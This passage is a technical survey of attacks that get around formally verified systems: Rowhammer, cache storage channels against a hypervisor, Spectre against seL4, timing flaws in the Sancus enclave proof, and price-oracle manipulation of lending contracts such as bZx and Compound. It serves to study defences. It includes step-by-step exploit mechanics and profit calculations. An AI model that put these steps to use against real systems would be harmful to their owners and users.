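Lin and colleagues carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics processor, an NVIDIA A6000, which has its own memory. They flipped only eight bits across four memory banks, and they assumed error correction was off. But one flip was enough to reduce the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. The damage is large because these models store each weight as a 16-bit number with a 5-bit exponent. Changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768.

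*Thunderhammer* (2025) describes Rowhammer bit flips caused by a peripheral device connected through an internal slot or a Thunderbolt port. This weakens the IOMMU as a safeguard for seL4's assumption about direct memory access, because Rowhammer changes memory rows that the device never addresses, and even an IOMMU that works perfectly doesn't prevent that.

*PVAC* (2026) explains that the latest version of the DDR5 standard gives each row its own activation counter, so that the memory can refresh neighbouring rows before the count gets dangerously high. In 2014, Kim and colleagues had considered a counter for every row too expensive. As of 2025, Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system that had adopted the new counters.

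### Putting the physics into a model

A verified model can include Rowhammer if someone describes its effects precisely enough. In a 2026 draft, Berger and Naseredini, in *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, do this for a small programming language without modelling any circuits. Normally, writing a value produces one definite new memory. In their model it produces a probability distribution over possible new memories, and so does reading:

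write: location × value × memory → Dist(memory)

read: location × memory → Dist(value × memory)

Dist(*X*) stands for the probability distributions over *X*. Everything else in the language works as before.

The model's physical content is a victim set *V*(*x*) for each location *x*, containing the locations that an access to *x* might disturb. In real memory, these are the cells within a few rows of *x*, a distance that Berger and Naseredini call the blast radius. Bits in the victim set may flip with any probability, even with certainty, but none flip outside it.

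They use this model to prove that a known defence works. The defence places data so far apart in memory that no access to one item can disturb another. Let *L* be the set of protected locations. The theorem requires that

*V*(*x*) ∩ *L* = ∅ for every *x* in *L*,

and that the program uses no location outside *L*. Under these conditions, after any number of steps, the contents of *L* and the rest of the program to be run are exactly what they would have been without Rowhammer. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof.

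Both conditions are necessary. If *x* and *y* are neighbours and a program sets *x* to 1 and then keeps adding 1 to *y*, *x* may eventually stop being 1. If the program uses an unprotected location *z* next to *x*, its accesses to *z* can corrupt *x* even when the protected locations are far apart.

Berger and Naseredini prove a similar result for confidentiality. If the data is separated, a program leaks secrets under Rowhammer only if it would also leak them without Rowhammer.

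The theorem replaces the assumption that an access changes nothing else with a weaker one, that it changes nothing outside its victim set. Engineers still have to measure each device to find out how large that set is, because manufacturers don't publish the layout of their rows and chips sometimes replace a faulty row with a spare one elsewhere. Engineers can also misjudge how far an access disturbs other rows. Half-Double, a 2022 attack that the draft cites, flipped bits beyond the immediately adjacent rows. A layout designed to protect only against immediate neighbours could appear to satisfy the theorem's conditions and still fail.

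The model also leaves out how disturbance builds up over many activations. In it, the chance of a flip depends only on the current contents of memory and the victim set. Berger and Naseredini acknowledge this restriction and expect a similar proof to work without it. That seems plausible, since the proof uses only the limits on where flips can occur, not how likely they are.

In the model, a bit flip can happen only when the program reads or writes memory, and only in the victim set of that access. Govindavajhala and Appel heated memory with a spotlight, which could flip bits anywhere at any time, so their attack would escape this theorem too.

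### What engineers knew beforehand

Engineers had reason to doubt that hardware always executes correctly long before researchers used a lamp to cause memory errors and defeat Java's type system. IBM published studies of radiation-induced errors in computer electronics in 1996, and Govindavajhala and Appel drew from one of them an estimate that a typical PC of that year might have had about one memory error a month. Both the Java and RSA escapes depend on physical knowledge. Java's type system assumes that memory keeps its values, and knowing that heat or radiation can change them is enough to identify that assumption. For RSA, the attacker needs to know that a circuit can produce a wrong result, and the rest follows from the specification.

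Foreseeing Rowhammer requires the more specific knowledge that activating one row often enough can discharge cells in another before the next refresh. According to Kim and colleagues, manufacturers had known about the general problem of disturbance between cells since the Intel 1103, the first commercial DRAM chip. A published set of factory tests included one called "hammer", which wrote to each cell a thousand times to check that its neighbours kept their values. This was the right kind of test, but a thousand writes is far fewer than the 139,000 activations that later caused errors.

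By 2012 Intel was filing patent applications on "row hammer", but the first did not become public until January 2014. Later that year, Kim and colleagues published their measurements and warned that a program could breach memory protection. Their paper predates the first demonstrated attacks in 2015 and rests entirely on the behaviour of memory chips, so Rowhammer also counts as a case of physical knowledge.

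Few people acted on the warning. Black Hat's *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges* (2015), the abstract of a conference talk, recalls that most people still regarded Rowhammer as only a reliability issue. The flips seemed random and therefore impractical to exploit. Kim and colleagues had already measured how often the same cells failed again, and their figures showed that the flips were largely predictable. Recognising the danger required closer attention to the physical evidence but no knowledge of any attacker's character.

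The team that finished the first seL4 proof in 2009 could not have read this Rowhammer research, but it could have read Govindavajhala and Appel. They gave a reason to doubt that memory keeps its contents, and even suggested that an attacker might heat particular chips by using them heavily. The defence they recommended, error-correcting memory, would have helped against Rowhammer but not stopped it completely. The usual kind corrects one wrong bit in each 64-bit word and detects two, but Kim and colleagues found 2,266 words with three or four vulnerable bits in their worst module.

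## Side channels that verified models left out

Rowhammer and fault injection make hardware compute incorrectly, but a side-channel attack can succeed even when the hardware computes correctly. A side channel leaks a secret through some effect of a computation other than its intended output, such as how long it takes, how much power it draws or what it leaves behind in shared hardware. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) describes the most studied kind, the timing channel, which exists wherever the timing of observable events depends on a secret.

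### Why a model without a clock cannot express a timing leak

Proofs of confidentiality usually compare two runs of a system that differ only in the secret. Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, write the condition as

*A*[*T*(*s*₀)] ≡ *A*[*T*(*s*₁)].

Here *T* is the trusted program, *s*₀ and *s*₁ are any two values of the secret, and *A* is the attacker's code running around *T*. The sign ≡ means the two runs look the same to someone who sees only a chosen set of observations, *O*.

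The result depends on what *O* contains. In one example, a program writes 42 to its own private memory if its secret is 0. The attacker can't read that memory, so if *O* contains only the program's outputs, a run with secret 0 looks the same as a run with secret 1. But an attacker with a timer can tell them apart. The timer shows 12 cycles at the end if the secret is 0 and 5 cycles if it is 1, because the write and the jump that follows it take 7 cycles.

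A model that describes only registers and memory doesn't include time, so nobody can add the timer to *O*. Caches raise the same problem. A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data, so the speed of an access depends on what other programs have used. Suppose the state of the real machine is (*m*, *k*, *t*), where *m* is the contents of memory, *k* the contents of the cache and *t* the time. With a model that contains only *m*, we can prove that the attacker's part of *m* is the same for every secret, but *k* and *t* may still differ. A more careful proof wouldn't help, because the leak can't be expressed in the model.

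### A hypervisor verified without caches

A model that leaves out the cache can also miss attacks that change data. *Cache Storage Channels* (2016), by Guanciale, Nemati, Baumann and Dam, demonstrates such an attack on an ARMv7 hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems on one machine and keeps them apart. The hypervisor's developers had proved this separation using a model without caches.

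Each guest operating system writes its own page tables, but the hypervisor checks each table before the processor uses it and rejects any entry that would give the guest access to forbidden memory. In a model with a single memory, the processor always uses the same table that the hypervisor checked.

On a real ARMv7 processor, software can reach one physical location through two virtual addresses and mark one of them cacheable and the other uncacheable. Accesses through the uncacheable address go straight to main memory, and the hardware doesn't keep the cached copy in step. A malicious guest can exploit this mismatch as follows:

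1. The guest writes a harmless table entry and makes sure that both main memory and the cache contain it.
2. It writes a malicious entry through the uncacheable address, which changes main memory but not the cache.
3. The hypervisor reads the entry through the cache, finds it harmless and accepts the table.
4. The cache discards its copy to make room for other data. Nothing has modified that copy, so the cache doesn't write it back.
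5. The processor reads the malicious entry from main memory and gives the guest access to memory that the hypervisor meant to protect.

The proof remained valid for the model, but the real hypervisor no longer had the integrity property.

Guanciale and colleagues used the same mismatch to steal secrets. An attacker stores different values in the cache and in main memory, lets the victim run, and then reads the location. The value shows whether the victim's activity pushed the attacker's copy out of the cache. They used this method to recover a 128-bit encryption key from a protected service on a Raspberry Pi 2. The attacker only reads values and needs no clock, so a proof that set aside only timing channels would still have overstated the system's security.

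A hypervisor can prevent the attack on its integrity by requiring page tables to stay in memory that guests can reach only through the cache, or by clearing the relevant cache entries before it checks a table. Guanciale and colleagues also proposed a method for proving that such defences work. In 2018 the same four researchers extended the hypervisor's proof to a model with caches. The repaired proof requires the cache and main memory to hold the same value at every location the hypervisor uses to make a decision, except where the cache holds a change it has not yet written back. The machine then behaves as if it had a single memory, so the original reasoning applies again.

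A defender could have foreseen this attack from knowledge of ARMv7 caches. Arm had warned in its manual that mismatched settings could make copies of the same data differ, and Klein and colleagues had in 2010 listed cache management among seL4's assumptions. The hypervisor's specification already forbade guests to change each other's memory, so the defender didn't need to know anything more about what an attacker wanted.

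### seL4 and Spectre

The written assumptions of seL4's 2013 confidentiality theorem excluded timing, because the kernel's verification "has no concept of time", in the words of *Can We Prove Time Protection?*

Researchers already had good reason to worry about the omission, because they had published attacks that recovered encryption keys through caches in 2006 and through branch prediction in 2007. Spectre, which became public in January 2018, combined the two in a way that most programmers were unprepared for, despite the earlier work.

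A processor often reaches a branch before it has the data to decide which way to go. It guesses from past behaviour, keeps executing, and discards the results if the guess was wrong. Suppose a program receives a number *x* from an attacker and checks that *x* is smaller than the length of a list *A*. If so, it reads *A*[*x*] and uses the result to choose a block of a second table, *B*.

The attacker first supplies many valid values of *x*, which trains the processor to predict that the check will succeed. Then the attacker supplies an *x* far beyond the end of *A*, at the position of a secret byte whose value is, say, 83. The processor predicts that the check will succeed, reads the 83 and loads block 83 of *B* into the cache. When the check fails, the processor discards the result, but block 83 remains in the cache. The attacker then times a read of each of the 256 blocks, finds that block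 83 is unusually fast and so learns the secret.

In a model that runs one instruction after another, the program never reads the secret byte, because the check fails. To represent Spectre, such a model would need to include instructions that the processor starts and then abandons, as well as a clock and a cache.

Users could therefore learn from the 2013 exclusion that the theorem didn't protect them against timing attacks, but they couldn't learn about Spectre from it. A careful programmer might have responded by writing code whose running time and memory accesses never depended on a secret. That code could still leak secrets through Spectre, because the processor can perform memory accesses that the program itself would never make.

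A defender could have gone further in response to the exclusion by isolating all the hardware state that affects timing. This would stop a program in one partition from detecting traces left by a program in another, even though the processor would still make wrong predictions. To design that defence, a defender needs to understand processors but doesn't need to know anything about the attacker except that they want to read a secret. Spectre's route between partitions therefore counts as a case of physical knowledge, although the 2013 documents gave much less warning of the abandoned instructions than of the timing channel.

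### Proving time protection

The seL4 researchers call this kind of isolation time protection, by analogy with memory protection. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes the proof work as still under way in 2026. That work follows a principle from Qian Ge and colleagues, who built and tested time protection in an experimental version of the kernel. The principle is that all hardware state that can affect timing must either be divisible between programs or return to a predictable condition before the next program runs.

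The kernel can divide the larger caches, which processors index by physical address, by giving programs memory that maps to different parts of the cache. It can't do this for the smallest caches and the branch predictors inside each processor core, so it has to clear them whenever it switches between partitions. It then has to wait until a fixed time before starting the next program, so that the length of the switch doesn't leak information either.

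Ge found that the x86 and Arm processors tested had no instruction for flushing many of these components. Some components couldn't be turned off either, which left timing channels that no operating system could close. On x86, software could flush the smallest cache only by flushing every other level as well, which was too slow. None of the platforms had a hardware mechanism for waiting until a fixed time, although waiting in software worked well when measured.

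A proof of time protection therefore needs a hardware contract that states which components affect timing and how the kernel can divide or reset them. The theorem is then that the kernel prevents these leaks if the hardware meets the contract. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes an effort to build on the existing confidentiality proofs, which use a scheduler that gives each partition fixed time slices in rotation.

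Verification has also influenced the choice of defence. Where a processor had no flush instruction, Ge sometimes filled a cache with known data instead. Sison reports that the team found it infeasible to verify this method without an accurate model of which data each cache discards. Manufacturers might reasonably refuse to publish the details needed for such a model, whereas providing a flush instruction reveals much less about a processor's design.

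Hardware that meets the requirements now exists. The team has worked with ETH Zürich on Cheshire, a platform based on the open RISC-V instruction set. Its fence.t instruction flushes all the state inside a core and waits until a set time. Software can also divide Cheshire's large cache into partitions of different sizes and flush them one at a time.

A finished proof would replace the exclusion of timing with a contract listing hardware guarantees that engineers can test. If a processor had a component that affected timing and that fence.t didn't reset, the contract would be false, and attackers might exploit that component despite the new proof. Finding such a component would again take physical knowledge.

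### Interrupts and the Sancus proof

Sancus is a much simpler processor, with no caches or speculation. It is an open-source research design for small connected devices, based on the MSP430, a 16-bit Texas Instruments processor. Sancus supports enclaves, which are protected areas of memory for a program and its data. Other software, including the operating system, can enter an enclave only at one fixed address and can't read its contents.

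The original design disabled interrupts while an enclave ran. An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor pause its current program and run other code, called a handler. Without interrupts, an enclave stuck in an endless loop could block the whole device. In 2020, Busi, Noorman and colleagues added interrupts and proved, in *Provably Secure Isolation for Interruptible Enclaved Execution on Small Microprocessors*, that the interrupts gave attackers no new way to learn an enclave's secrets. They assumed an attacker who controls all the software outside the enclave and can trigger an interrupt at any chosen cycle.

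One of their examples is an enclave that checks a password. It takes 18 cycles if the password is right and 16 if it is wrong, so an attacker with a timer can tell which. The programmer can hide the difference by adding two instructions that do nothing for one cycle each. After the branch, the instructions then take

right password: 4 + 1 = 5 cycles

wrong password: 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5 cycles.

But interrupts reveal the difference again. The processor finishes its current instruction before it starts the handler, so an interrupt that arrives just after the branch waits 4 cycles if the password is right and 1 if it is wrong. Even if every interrupt is made to wait the same time, the attacker can resume the enclave and measure how long it takes to finish, which is 1 cycle for the right password and 4 for the wrong one.

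Busi and colleagues solved this by adding padding, or deliberate waiting, both before the handler starts and after it ends. If an interrupt arrives at time *tₐ* and the current instruction ends at time *t*, the first padding is

6 − (*t* − *tₐ*) cycles,

and the second is *t* − *tₐ* cycles. The number 6 is the length of the longest instruction in the model. In the password example, both measurements now come out the same:

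| | Right password | Wrong password |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the current instruction | 4 | 1 |
| First padding | 2 | 5 |
| **Total wait before the handler** | **6** | **6** |
| Second padding | 4 | 1 |
| Rest of the enclave's program | 1 | 4 |
| **Total time after the handler** | **5** | **5** |

An attacker could also learn which way a branch went by interrupting the enclave repeatedly and counting its instructions, since two instructions follow the branch in one case and four in the other. The design therefore allows new interrupts during the second padding and pads those too.

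The theorem compares two models, one in which enclaves ignore interrupts (H) and one with padded interrupts (L). Two enclaves *M* and *M′* are equivalent in a model if no attacker in that model can distinguish them. The theorem states that, for all *M* and *M′*,

*M* ≃ᴴ *M′* if and only if *M* ≃ᴸ *M′*.

The theorem guarantees only that interrupts don't make leaks worse, not that an enclave's secrets are safe. The unbalanced password check leaks in both models, and the programmer has to fix it.

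Work on the proof also exposed problems in the design. For example, one enclave might always return 0, while another reads the same unprotected memory location twice and returns the difference. Without interrupts, the second enclave also always returns 0. With interrupts, an attacker can change the value between the two reads and tell the enclaves apart. Busi and colleagues therefore prohibited enclaves from accessing unprotected memory.

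They also stated the main limits of the result. The proof requires every instruction to have a predictable duration, so it doesn't apply to processors with caches or speculation. The model has only one enclave, and it leaves out cryptography and the mechanism that lets a remote user check what an enclave contains.

### Where the real processor differed from the model

Two years later, in *Mind the Gap* (2022), Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens looked for attacks on Sancus and a second verified design, VRASED. Van Bulck and Piessens had worked on the Sancus proof. VRASED lets a user check remotely what software a small device is running. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018) compares three designs and describes only VRASED as rigorously specified and verified.

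Bognar and colleagues found numerous attacks on the real implementations, all of which violated properties the designers had proved. They traced the attacks to differences between the model and the implementation, attacker abilities missing from the model, and errors of deduction. In *Beyond the Surface*, Van Bulck (2024) counts more than 16 mismatches and omissions across the two systems, drawing partly on *Bridging the Gap*.

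The seven differences between Sancus and its model were as follows:

| The model | The real processor |
|---|---|
| Returning from an interrupt doesn't slow the next instruction | The next instruction takes one extra cycle |
| No instruction takes more than 6 cycles | One instruction takes 7 |
| A handler can resume an interrupted enclave only once | It can do so several times |
| A handler can't restart an interrupted enclave from the beginning | It can |
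| Only one enclave exists | Software can create several |
| Enclaves can't access unprotected memory | They can |
| Enclaves can't change how interrupts work | They can |

The 7-cycle instruction shows how a small error can defeat the padding. If an interrupt arrives as that instruction starts, the first padding should last 6 − 7 = −1 cycles. The processor can't wait a negative number of cycles, so the handler starts later than it would after any other instruction, and the attacker learns which instruction was running.

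Access to unprotected memory caused a different leak. Suppose an enclave writes 42 to a public location on both sides of a secret branch, but one instruction earlier on one side. Without interrupts, the attacker can look only after the enclave has finished, and sees 42 either way. But an attacker who interrupts the enclave between the two possible write times sees either 42 or the old value, depending on which side ran. The 2020 paper had prohibited such access for a closely related reason, but the processor didn't enforce the prohibition.

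A defender could have found most of these differences by comparing the processor's published source code with the model. Because Sancus is open-source hardware, its code shows even how long each instruction takes. On a commercial chip, someone would have to measure those times, so the two timing errors are the clearest cases of physical knowledge. Finding the missing checks on memory and interrupts required careful reading and hardly any physics. ALVIE, an automated tool, later rediscovered six of the seven differences and found two new ones.

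A defender could identify each false assumption by asking whether the processor behaved as modeled. This did not require knowing how the engineers who made the errors thought, though someone who knew the team's habits might well have guessed which checks it would forget.

The most novel attack in the 2022 study was a side channel that used direct memory access. The Sancus model can't express such an attack because its only external device can exchange data with the processor and send interrupts, but can't access memory by itself. Adding direct memory access to the threat model requires knowing only what devices can do.

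Bognar and colleagues published patches for the flaws where they could, but warned that the patches didn't address the underlying causes or rule out further flaws. They also pointed out that at least three later designs built on VRASED's code and security arguments, so its errors could spread to those systems even if their developers made no mistakes of their own. They demonstrated an attack on one of these designs, APEX.

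### The error in the Sancus proof

In 2024 *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, by Busi, Degano and colleagues, showed that the Sancus theorem itself was false, although it had still seemed sound after the 2022 study. Five of the seven researchers had also worked on the original proof.

The mistake concerned exceptions, which occur when a program attempts something forbidden. In the Sancus model, an enclave that tries to write to public memory causes an exception, and control passes to an exception handler the attacker wrote. The processor waits until the end of the forbidden instruction before starting this handler.

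The counterexample is an enclave that branches on a secret. If the secret isn't zero, the enclave runs two instructions that do nothing for one cycle each, and then a 4-cycle instruction that tries to write to public memory. If the secret is zero, it immediately runs a 6-cycle instruction that also tries to write there. Either way, the exception handler starts after the same time:

1 + 1 + 4 = 6 cycles.

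An attacker without interrupts therefore can't tell the two cases apart. But an attacker with interrupts can schedule one to arrive immediately after the branch. If the secret isn't zero, the interrupt arrives during a harmless 1-cycle instruction. The processor finishes that instruction and starts the interrupt handler before any exception has occurred. If the secret is zero, the interrupt arrives during the forbidden 6-cycle instruction. When that instruction ends, the exception takes priority, so the processor drops the waiting interrupt and starts the exception handler.

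The attacker wrote both handlers and only has to see which one runs. Padding the interrupt can't prevent this, because in one of the two cases the interrupt handler never starts. The enclaves are equivalent in model H but not in model L, which contradicts the theorem. The researchers confirmed the same behaviour in the processor's published implementation.

The original proof tried to show that whenever an attacker with interrupts can distinguish two enclaves, an attacker without interrupts can too. It described how to construct the second attacker from a record of what the first one sees. No such second attacker exists for this pair of enclaves, because both exceptions happen at the same time.

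The repair changes when the exception handler starts. In the corrected model, it starts when the forbidden instruction begins, which is 2 cycles after the branch if the secret isn't zero and 0 cycles after it if the secret is zero. The real processor detects the violation only while it is executing the instruction, so the researchers proposed that it always start the handler 6 cycles after the instruction begins. The handler then starts

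2 + 6 = 8 cycles after the branch if the secret isn't zero, and

0 + 6 = 6 cycles after the branch if it is zero.

Even an attacker without interrupts can now distinguish the two cases. The two models agree again because the leak is visible in both, but programmers have to avoid writing enclaves that leak this way. An enclave that looked safe under the old rule may therefore need rewriting.

The theorem was false, so this attack did not escape a valid proof. A defender could have found it by working through the model's rules for interrupts and exceptions, with no knowledge of attackers beyond the model's assumptions. Earlier attacks on Intel's enclaves had combined the same two mechanisms, which might have suggested where to look. The original proof was done by hand, and Busi and colleagues recommend machine-checked proofs for such models. A sound proof checker would have rejected the faulty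 step, but it would not have detected the processor's 7-cycle instruction.

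## Oracle manipulation and economic exploits against correct contracts

A smart contract can behave exactly as its model predicts and still pay out too much, because it acts on a price that comes from outside the contract. In Rowhammer and timing attacks, by contrast, a real machine does something its model left out.

The usual victims are lending contracts, which hold depositors' money and lend it to anyone who puts up collateral worth more than the loan. The contract has no information about the borrower, so the collateral is its only protection. The borrowing limit *c* is the fraction of the collateral's value that the contract will lend. If *c* is 75%, someone who puts up $1,000 worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, can borrow up to $750.

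If the price of ether then falls so far that the loan exceeds the limit, the contract lets anyone repay part of the loan and take collateral worth slightly more than the repayment, which is called liquidation. This bonus gives strangers a reason to repay before the collateral is worth less than the debt.

To value the collateral, the contract needs a price oracle. One convenient source of prices is a constant-product pool, a contract that holds two assets and trades them with anyone. If the pool holds *x* ether and *y* dollars, it accepts any trade that leaves *xy* unchanged, apart from a small fee. Its price for a small trade is *y*/*x* dollars per ether, so the price rises as people buy ether from it.

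### A manipulation worked through

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ether and $2,000,000. Its price is $2,000, the same as everywhere else. A lender uses the pool's current price as its oracle, lends up to 75% of the value of collateral, and has plenty of dollars to lend. Ignoring fees, an attacker can do the following:

1. The attacker adds $2,000,000 to the pool, which now holds $4,000,000. To keep the product at 2,000,000,000, the pool must hold 500 ether, so it pays out the other 500.
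2. The pool's price is now 4,000,000/500 = $8,000.
3. The attacker deposits the 500 ether with the lender. The lender values it at $4,000,000 and lends $3,000,000.
4. The attacker keeps the $3,000,000 and never repays the loan.

Ether still sells for $2,000 elsewhere, so the accounts are:

| Party | Gave up | Received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | $2,000,000 | $3,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |
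| Lender | $3,000,000 | 500 ether, worth $1,000,000 | −$2,000,000 |
| Pool | 500 ether, worth $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

The attacker overpaid the pool by $1,000,000, and the lender's loss covered both that and the attacker's profit.

A proof that the lender never lends more than 75% of the collateral's reported value would hold at every step. The false assumption is that the reported price is close to what the collateral would sell for.

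To find out when the attack pays, let the pool hold *D* dollars and *E* ether, and let the attacker add *aD* dollars. The pool's ether falls to *E*/(1 + *a*), so the attacker receives *aE*/(1 + *a*). The price rises from *D*/*E* to (1 + *a*)²*D*/*E*. The lender therefore values the collateral at *a*(1 + *a*)*D* and lends *c* times that. The attacker's profit is

*ca*(1 + *a*)*D* − *aD* = *aD*[*c*(1 + *a*) − 1],

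which is positive when

*a* > 1/*c* − 1.

With *c* = 0.75, the attacker breaks even by adding a third of the pool's dollars, about $667,000, and makes a profit by adding more. The break-even fraction doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs or personality, or on the size of the pool. A larger pool costs more to manipulate, but the manipulation also pays more, as long as the lender has enough money to lend.

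### Flash loans and the bZx attack

The attacker in this example left $1,000,000 behind in the pool. Anyone could now collect it by buying 500 ether elsewhere for $1,000,000 and selling it to the pool for $2,000,000. If the attacker makes this trade, the pool returns to its original state and the attacker's profit equals the lender's entire loss of $2,000,000. With this trade included, the attack is profitable whenever the reported price is more than 1/*c* times the true one. For this lender, the price must rise by just over a third, which the attacker can cause by adding about $309,000 to the pool.

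The attacker doesn't need to own that money and can borrow it through a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so the lender can offer huge sums to strangers without risking a default.

Dave, Sjöberg and Sun (2021), in *Towards Verified Price Oracles for Decentralized Exchange Protocols*, describe an attack of this kind on the lending protocol bZx on 18 February 2020. The attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ether and spent 900 of it on sUSD, a dollar token, through Kyber, the exchange from which bZx took its prices. This pushed up Kyber's price for sUSD. The attacker then spent 3,518 ether on more sUSD from a larger seller whose price moved less, deposited the total of about 1.1 million sUSD with bZx, and borrowed 6,796 ether. At the larger seller's price, the collateral was worth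 only about 4,100 ether. After repaying the flash loan, the attacker had

7,500 − 900 − 3,518 + 6,796 − 7,500 = 2,378 ether

left over. bZx lost about $600,000.

Dave and colleagues attribute the loss to a mistake in the financial model, not to a contract that implemented a sound model incorrectly. The mistake was foreseeable, because in 2019 Guillermo Angeris and colleagues had published a formula for the cost of moving the price in a constant-product pool, using only the pool's trading rule and balances. A defender who had read it could have asked how much a false price would be worth to a borrower. When an attack like this succeeds against a lender with a valid proof, it is an escape, and foreseeing it requires knowledge of payoffs.

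### Compound on 26 November 2020

Compound is a widely used lending protocol on Ethereum. According to Compound's *Security* page, the company Certora formally verified it with an automated tool that also checks new versions of the code.

On 26 November 2020, the price of Dai, a stablecoin intended to be worth one dollar, jumped. Many Compound users had borrowed Dai. *SoK*, the survey of decentralised finance, reports that it traded at $1.30 on the exchange Coinbase Pro over about 20 minutes before returning to a dollar. Compound's price feed relied on Coinbase and briefly put Dai at $1.23.

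Debts in Dai therefore looked 23% larger than a few minutes earlier. Borrowers whose collateral was in other assets could be liquidated if they had been using more than 1/1.23, or about 81%, of their borrowing limit. The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations* (2020) reported $88.4 million of liquidated collateral, and Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that 124 users were affected. The total on an earlier busy day, in July 2020, was $6.3 million.

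Suppose one of these users owed 100 Dai. A liquidator could repay the debt with tokens that normally cost $100. Compound valued the repayment at $123, added an 8% bonus and handed over about $133 of the user's collateral. (*SoK* gives the bonus as 5%, which was the figure in 2019, but a later compensation proposal on the voting site Tally used 8%.)

*Flashot* (2021), a paper on visualising flash loans, traces one liquidation from that day, and its exchange rates confirm the higher figure. A bot borrowed about 46 million Dai in a flash loan, repaid a user's debt, and received 51.945 units of Compound's deposit token for each Dai, 1.08 times the normal rate of 48.097. The bot kept about $3.6 million after repaying its loan and the 0.3% fee. The collateral was also Dai, so the false price affected the debt and the collateral equally, and the user lost only the bonus.

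### Whether anyone manipulated the price

Nobody has established whether the jump was deliberate. In their 2020 survey of lending pools, also titled *SoK*, Massimo Bartoletti, James Chiang and Alberto Lluch-Lafuente explain how it could have been. Someone who controls a lender's price feed can make sound accounts look under-collateralised and then liquidate them at a discount. Bartoletti and his coauthors cite Compound as evidence that this is feasible, but they too consider the intent unclear.

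Dai's price could also have risen on 26 November without manipulation. *(In)Stability for the Blockchain* (2019) models what happens to Dai when the price of ether falls. People create Dai by borrowing against ether, and many of them rush to buy Dai to repay their loans when ether falls. In March 2020 ether lost about half its value in a day, and these buyers paid about $1.10 per Dai. Cryptocurrency prices also fell around 26 November.

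A jump of 30% is much larger than that, though, and it didn't happen in every market. Bitpush reports that Uniswap, a large group of constant-product pools, also recorded the inflated price, while prices on the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex stayed relatively stable. This suggests a shortage of sellers in particular markets, but one large honest buyer could have caused the jump as easily as a manipulator. The liquidation bot's profit doesn't show which it was, since anybody could liquidate these accounts once Compound had accepted the price.

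Lehar and Parlour (2022) found evidence that liquidators sometimes trade to push loans into liquidation. This makes it plausible that liquidators manipulate prices for profit, but it doesn't identify who bought Dai that morning.

If nobody manipulated the price, the event wasn't an attack, so it wasn't an escape either. But the same assumption failed in both cases, and a defender could have questioned it without knowing whether anyone would exploit it.

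### What the proof covered and what the auditors had warned about

Compound's security page mentions a specification of "security principles" but doesn't list them. Certora warns its customers that its tool checks only the cases covered by the specification. In another Certora project from the same year, *Formal Verification of Aave’s protocol-V2* (2020), the main contracts were the lending pool and the tokens that represent deposits and debts, and did not include the price oracle.

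No proof about Compound's contracts, whatever the specification, could have guaranteed that the Dai price they received was correct. The contracts receive the price as a number, and nothing in their code connects that number to what people are paying on Kraken. A proof could show at most that the contracts liquidate only accounts that exceed their limits at the price they receive.

When the security company OpenZeppelin (2019) audited Compound the year before, it didn't review the oracle, which Compound was about to replace, and assumed that the price feeds were "available, honest and not compromised". The feed may well have met all three conditions on 26 November, since it passed on a price at which people really were trading. Compound also needed to assume that the price on Coinbase was close to the price elsewhere. *SoK* distinguishes a manipulated market whose price an oracle reports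 correctly from an oracle that an attacker controls.

Later audits came closer to that assumption. An early design for the new oracle took the median of prices from several trusted sources. OpenZeppelin's *Compound Open Oracle Audit* warned that an attacker could manipulate the median more easily if there were few sources, and suggested requiring a minimum number. It also argued that sources would have more incentive to cheat as more projects came to rely on the oracle.

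By July 2020 the design had only one source, a single account that set the official price but had to keep it close to an average price from Uniswap (OpenZeppelin, 2020). The auditors thought this check greatly limited the account's power to manipulate the oracle. According to Leshner, the permitted difference was 20%. Even if the Uniswap average had stayed at $1, the check would have allowed a price of about $1.20, enough to expose anyone using more than 83% of their limit.

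Compound could have avoided the problem by fixing the price of Dai at $1. It had already done this for the stablecoins USDC and USDT because it considered a fixed price less risky than a trusted outside oracle, as OpenZeppelin reported in April 2020. But if a stablecoin with a fixed price collapses, the contract keeps lending against it as though it were still worth a dollar.

These records, which predate the liquidations, identify the small number of sources as a weakness. Their reasoning relies on the oracle's rules and the gains from a false price, so foreseeing the weakness required payoff knowledge. A defender who had read the records could have checked the open orders on Coinbase to see how much money it would take to raise the price of Dai by 20 or 30%. Compound has since switched to prices from Chainlink, which combines reports from many independent sources, and still checks them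 against a Uniswap average.

### A theorem about the cost of moving a price

Knowledge of payoffs can also go into a proof if someone writes it as a specification. Few developers had done so when *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, examined 516 vulnerabilities from 2021 and 2022. The tools of the time would have missed more than 80% of the exploitable ones, largely because nobody had described the financial properties to check. Oracle manipulation was the most common kind of real exploit among those the tools would have missed, at 38%.

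Dave and colleagues at the security company CertiK specified one such property for a constant-product pool. They wrote the pool in DeepSEA, a language whose compiler produces the program that runs on Ethereum and a mathematical model of it for the proof checker Coq. They then proved in Coq that trading cannot drain all of the pool's reserves and that moving its price has a minimum cost.

The second result builds on the 2019 formula. Let *R* be the number of dollars in the pool, and suppose an attacker raises the price by a fraction *ε*. If the attacker could buy or sell any amount of ether elsewhere at the true price, the amount they overpay is

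*C*(*ε*) = *R*(√(1 + *ε*) + 1/√(1 + *ε*) − 2).

In the worked example the price went from $2,000 to $8,000, so *ε* = 3 and

*C*(3) = 2,000,000 × (2 + 0.5 − 2) = $1,000,000.

This is the same $1,000,000 that the pool gained in the table.

Coq checked a simpler and weaker statement, that the cost is at least *R*√*ε*/20 or at least *Rε*²/48. For the example, the smaller of these is about $173,000. Dave and colleagues rounded the constants down because the automated part of the proof works with approximations.

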